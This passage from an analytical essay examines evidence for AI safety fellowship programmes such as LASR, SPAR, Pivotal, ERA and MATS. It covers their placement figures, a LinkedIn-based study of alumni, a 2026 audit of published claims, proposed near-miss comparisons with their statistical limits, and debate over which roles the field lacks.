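LASR Labs gives its 90% figure in a call for applications, where it names employers such as the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Coefficient Giving. It adds that many alumni have kept working with their supervisors or are doing AI safety research in doctoral programmes. It's unclear whether the 90% includes the doctoral students, or people who took a job in the field and have since left.

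Kairos explains more fully how it reached its figure of 80. An AI agent searched for people in Kairos's past records who now work full-time on AI safety, and staff then confirmed each job and decided whether the employer was committed enough to the cause to count. Kairos also supports organisers of university groups, and runs workshops and a residency for people who don't do research, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 80 came through SPAR.

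Kairos had counted more than 800 participants by autumn 2025 and SPAR has grown a lot since, so the total is probably well over 1,000, which would make the 80 at most 8% of it. That rate isn't directly comparable with LASR's, because LASR looks for people who hope to join a technical team within a year, whereas SPAR is less selective and many of its participants will still be studying when Kairos looks for their jobs. The two organisations may also count differently. A doctoral student working on AI safety might be in LASR's 90% but wouldn't have a full-time role of the kind Kairos looked for. LASR probably places a larger share of its participants, but these figures can't show how much larger, or whether its training is the reason.

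Pivotal's alumni come from seven cohorts. Häberli and colleagues name nine places where these alumni have gone to work. One of the nine, Anthropic's fellowship, is itself a training programme. Other alumni have started doctorates, and a few have founded organisations.

ERA chose the 27 alumni on its list because they work on risks from frontier AI, so 27 out of 200 isn't a placement rate either. The list is also slightly out of date. It places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but ERA's profile of Dennis lists Microsoft as the current employer.

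### Following alumni on LinkedIn

Christopher Clay collected more systematic data for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. The nine included ERA (84 people), Pivotal (67) and MATS (218), but not LASR or SPAR. After ERA, 17 people (20.2%) did another fellowship, compared with 10 (14.9%) after Pivotal and 15 (6.9%) after MATS.

With groups this small, the gap between ERA and Pivotal could easily be chance. The gap between ERA and MATS is less likely to be. Only 9.5% of ERA's alumni had done a fellowship before ERA, and Clay concludes that ERA feeds people into other programmes. Its strongest link was with GovAI's fellowship, and 13 people moved directly between the two.

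Clay thought so many repeat fellowships looked inefficient. Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* likewise lists "fellowship hopping" as a way the field loses people who could be in jobs. One reader replied to Clay that a fellowship is three months of money and mentorship for a career change, and some people need six. Deciding between these views would require data on what people did after their second fellowship. Clay's figures for repeat fellowships may also be too low, because some of the people profiled were still in their first.

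A later audit dates Clay's work to January 2024, which is probably a mistake for January 2026. Pivotal was still very small in January 2024, so Clay is unlikely to have found 67 of its alumni by then.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. The estimate was quick, relied on AI tools and personal judgement, and used no formal definition of AI safety work. The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because many people don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Even if Clay judged every profile correctly, the rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 40% to 90% if the profiles cover half of them, and from 27% to 93% if they cover a third. The true figure is more likely below 80% than above it, since people who leave the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek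 also suspects a lower figure, especially for short or remote programmes.

Clay counted about 30 people, or 4.5%, working at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Someone who thinks these companies are creating the danger might see some of those 30 jobs as a harm caused by the fellowships. A reader of Kairos's announcement similarly asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trains don't help AI companies move faster.

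### The 2026 audit

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited the published evidence of 17 talent programmes, including LASR, SPAR and ERA but not Pivotal. She used AI to find the programmes' claims and then checked every figure against the original page.

None of the 17 organisations and programmes that Thomas-Walters counted had published results for a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two put caveats beside their headline figure, and one published a full cost per outcome. The 17 overlap, because they include Kairos as well as SPAR and two other programmes that Kairos runs.

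LASR drew specific criticism because its 90% figure appears only in recruitment posts and the programme has never published an impact report. Thomas-Walters also found that better-funded programmes tended to disclose less. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp did this because it was struggling to raise money, and that programmes with secure funding had less reason to.

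The audit contrasts Kairos's evidence with its two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Kairos itself calls the search that found 80 people a "shallow retrospective". The contrast is a little unfair, because the funder may have had better evidence than Kairos put in its announcement. Dividing $50 million by 80 would also not give a valid cost per placement, because the grant pays for future work, including university groups, more workshops, an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of job candidates.

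### Would it have happened anyway?

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the participant would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Suppose a LASR participant takes a job at a research institute. If they would have found a similar job six months later, LASR gave the field six extra months of their work. If the institute had another equally good candidate, LASR affected who got the job but not how well it was done.

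The second condition is slightly too strict. The field still gains a researcher if the candidate who lost out goes on to do other useful safety work, but not if they return to their old career.

Programmes that discuss the first condition mostly ask their own participants about it. One 2023 fellow told ERA that without the fellowship it was "highly likely that I would not be working in my current position". That may be true, but people can't easily tell what they would have done, and ERA chose which accounts to publish. Some fellows are already in the field when they arrive. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes an Oxford undergraduate who had worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was due to work at another, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. ERA may have helped this person get the second position, but it didn't introduce them to AI safety.

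Kairos has slightly better evidence. It says many of the 80 had no contact with other AI safety programmes, and it surveys participants before and after each of its own programmes. This makes it less likely that another programme was responsible. But a motivated person whom SPAR had turned away might have joined something else.

Thomas-Walters found that 30% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined may well have entered AI safety without the programme's help. SPAR's participants are all willing to work unpaid, although part-time work is a much smaller commitment than three months of full-time work.

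### Comparing participants with near-misses

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. Programmes score their applicants, but the scores are a poor guide to which of two people close to the threshold will do better. In one exercise, a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings commonly moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who did best had started out "below average". If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, a later difference between them is probably due to the programme.

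The full version of the method, regression discontinuity, involves plotting a later outcome against the application score and looking for a jump at the threshold. Economists have used it to study start-up accelerators. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and who has published. Much of this information is public, so programmes could check past rounds without a survey, though they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to reuse the scores.

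Small cohorts are the main obstacle. Imagine that a programme admits 16 people, of whom 90% later work in AI safety, and that 60% of 16 near-misses do too. The programme seems to have raised the rate by 30 percentage points, so about a third of its placements would not have happened without it. The usual 95% margin of error for a gap between two groups of equal size is

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

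where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of people in each group. With rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and 16 people per group, the margin is about 28 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 2 to 58 points, which means the programme could be nearly useless or responsible for most of its placements. With 160 people in each group, the margin falls to about 9 points and the range narrows to between 21 and 39.

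LASR admits 12 to 16 people at a time, according to the audit, so it would need at least ten cohorts to reach 160. LASR, Pivotal and ERA together admit about 70 to 75 people per round and could get close in two rounds. Thomas-Walters recommends this kind of pooling, but it would only give an average for three quite different programmes.

Two other problems are specific to these programmes. First, applicants to SPAR and Pivotal apply to particular mentors, so there may be no single threshold. It would be fairer to compare the person a mentor chose with the next person on that mentor's list. Second, many narrowly rejected applicants will join another fellowship. If someone narrowly rejected by LASR goes to ERA and then gets a safety job, the comparison will make LASR look less useful, even if neither they nor the person LASR accepted would have got a job without some fellowship. It would measure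 LASR's benefit over the alternatives, which would help a funder choose between programmes but not decide whether such programmes should exist.

### Replies to the audit

Several people replied that placements are too narrow a measure. Kidd wrote that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety faster, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason someone was hired. Thomas-Walters answered that speed can be measured too, by comparing how long participants and near-misses take to find their first role. Such a comparison would help to interpret Kairos's figures. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start having an impact within 5 to 9 months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. But it attributes most of this change to people feeling more urgency about AI, which would presumably affect near-misses too.

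Programmes may also help employers by screening candidates. MATS Research found that the strongest hiring signal is having worked directly with someone, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. A fellowship gives a mentor about three months to form an opinion of a participant. Thomas-Walters accepted this as a real benefit and suggested asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent on finding the same person. Comparing participants with near-misses would not measure this benefit correctly, because if employers prefer LASR alumni just because LASR chose them, participants will get more jobs than near-misses even if they learned nothing.

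Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that the method compares the wrong people. They run their programme mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who they think often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and they would learn nothing about those three from a comparison at the threshold. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is probably true of getting a job, but less so of founding an organisation. Kidd quoted Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. One such case could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, though this one also rests on a participant's own account.

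Kidd also pointed out that the audit covers only published evidence. Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS without releasing them, and Kidd expects it has done the same for its other large grantees. A funder may know much more than the public about whether Kairos or ERA works. But applicants, other funders and rival programmes can't learn from unpublished evaluations, and several people in the discussion wanted Coefficient Giving to release its analyses.

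Another commenter suggested admitting some strong applicants by lottery, which would give the clearest evidence of how much the programmes caused. Kidd thought this would waste the time of mentors, who volunteer and want to choose whom they work with, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. These objections don't apply to a study of past applicants. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, and says it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

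### Which people are scarce?

Whether an employer would have filled a job equally well with someone else depends on how many other good candidates it had. In an April 2026 article, Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, argued that junior researchers are no longer the hardest people to find. They said "generalists" who can run programmes, manage staff, make grants or start organisations are scarcer. They reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but only 0 to 5 suitable people. They based this on their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and used the article to launch a training programme for generalists.

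This argument now includes an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. The audit credits it to Żurek, whose review gives no calculation. The estimate had appeared earlier that April in the Kairos and Constellation article, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (Topaz et al., 2026). The article gives it as the total for about 20 fellowships but doesn't show how they add up. Neav Topaz also gave feedback on Żurek's review, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

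The total is plausible, but SPAR's two rounds in 2026 probably account for around 900 to 1,000 people, or roughly 40% of it. That estimate assumes three or four people per project in the spring. Most SPAR participants work part-time, and anyone who completes two fellowships in the year may be counted twice. The number of new researchers ready for a full-time job is therefore much smaller than 2,000.

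Employers still want researchers. In a separate analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies that 80,000 Hours advertised over three years, Żurek (2026) found that 43% called for research skills, about 19% for operations skills and 14% for management. These figures leave out jobs filled privately. They also don't measure which jobs are hard to fill, and research jobs could be the easiest to fill even if they are the most common.

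It's also possible that generalists are available but employers overlook them. Someone who runs a career bootcamp commented on *AI safety is maturing* that they were surprised to read of a shortage of senior generalists, because their bootcamp attracts many experienced professionals who want to move into fields like AI safety.

If junior researchers are plentiful, LASR's placements are the easiest to question, because LASR trains people specifically for technical teams. Pivotal and ERA also prepare people for policy work, where Żurek found too little evidence to say which skills are in short supply. The handful of Pivotal alumni who founded organisations created jobs instead of competing for them.

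The shortage of senior researchers affects all four programmes directly, because fellowships also use these researchers' time. MATS Research found that many organisations can't take on more juniors because they have too few people to supervise them, and Kidd says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Supervising LASR's teams probably takes less time per participant than mentoring one-to-one at Pivotal and ERA. SPAR's less experienced mentors may become the supervisors the field lacks, but Kairos hasn't reported how many go on to lead teams.
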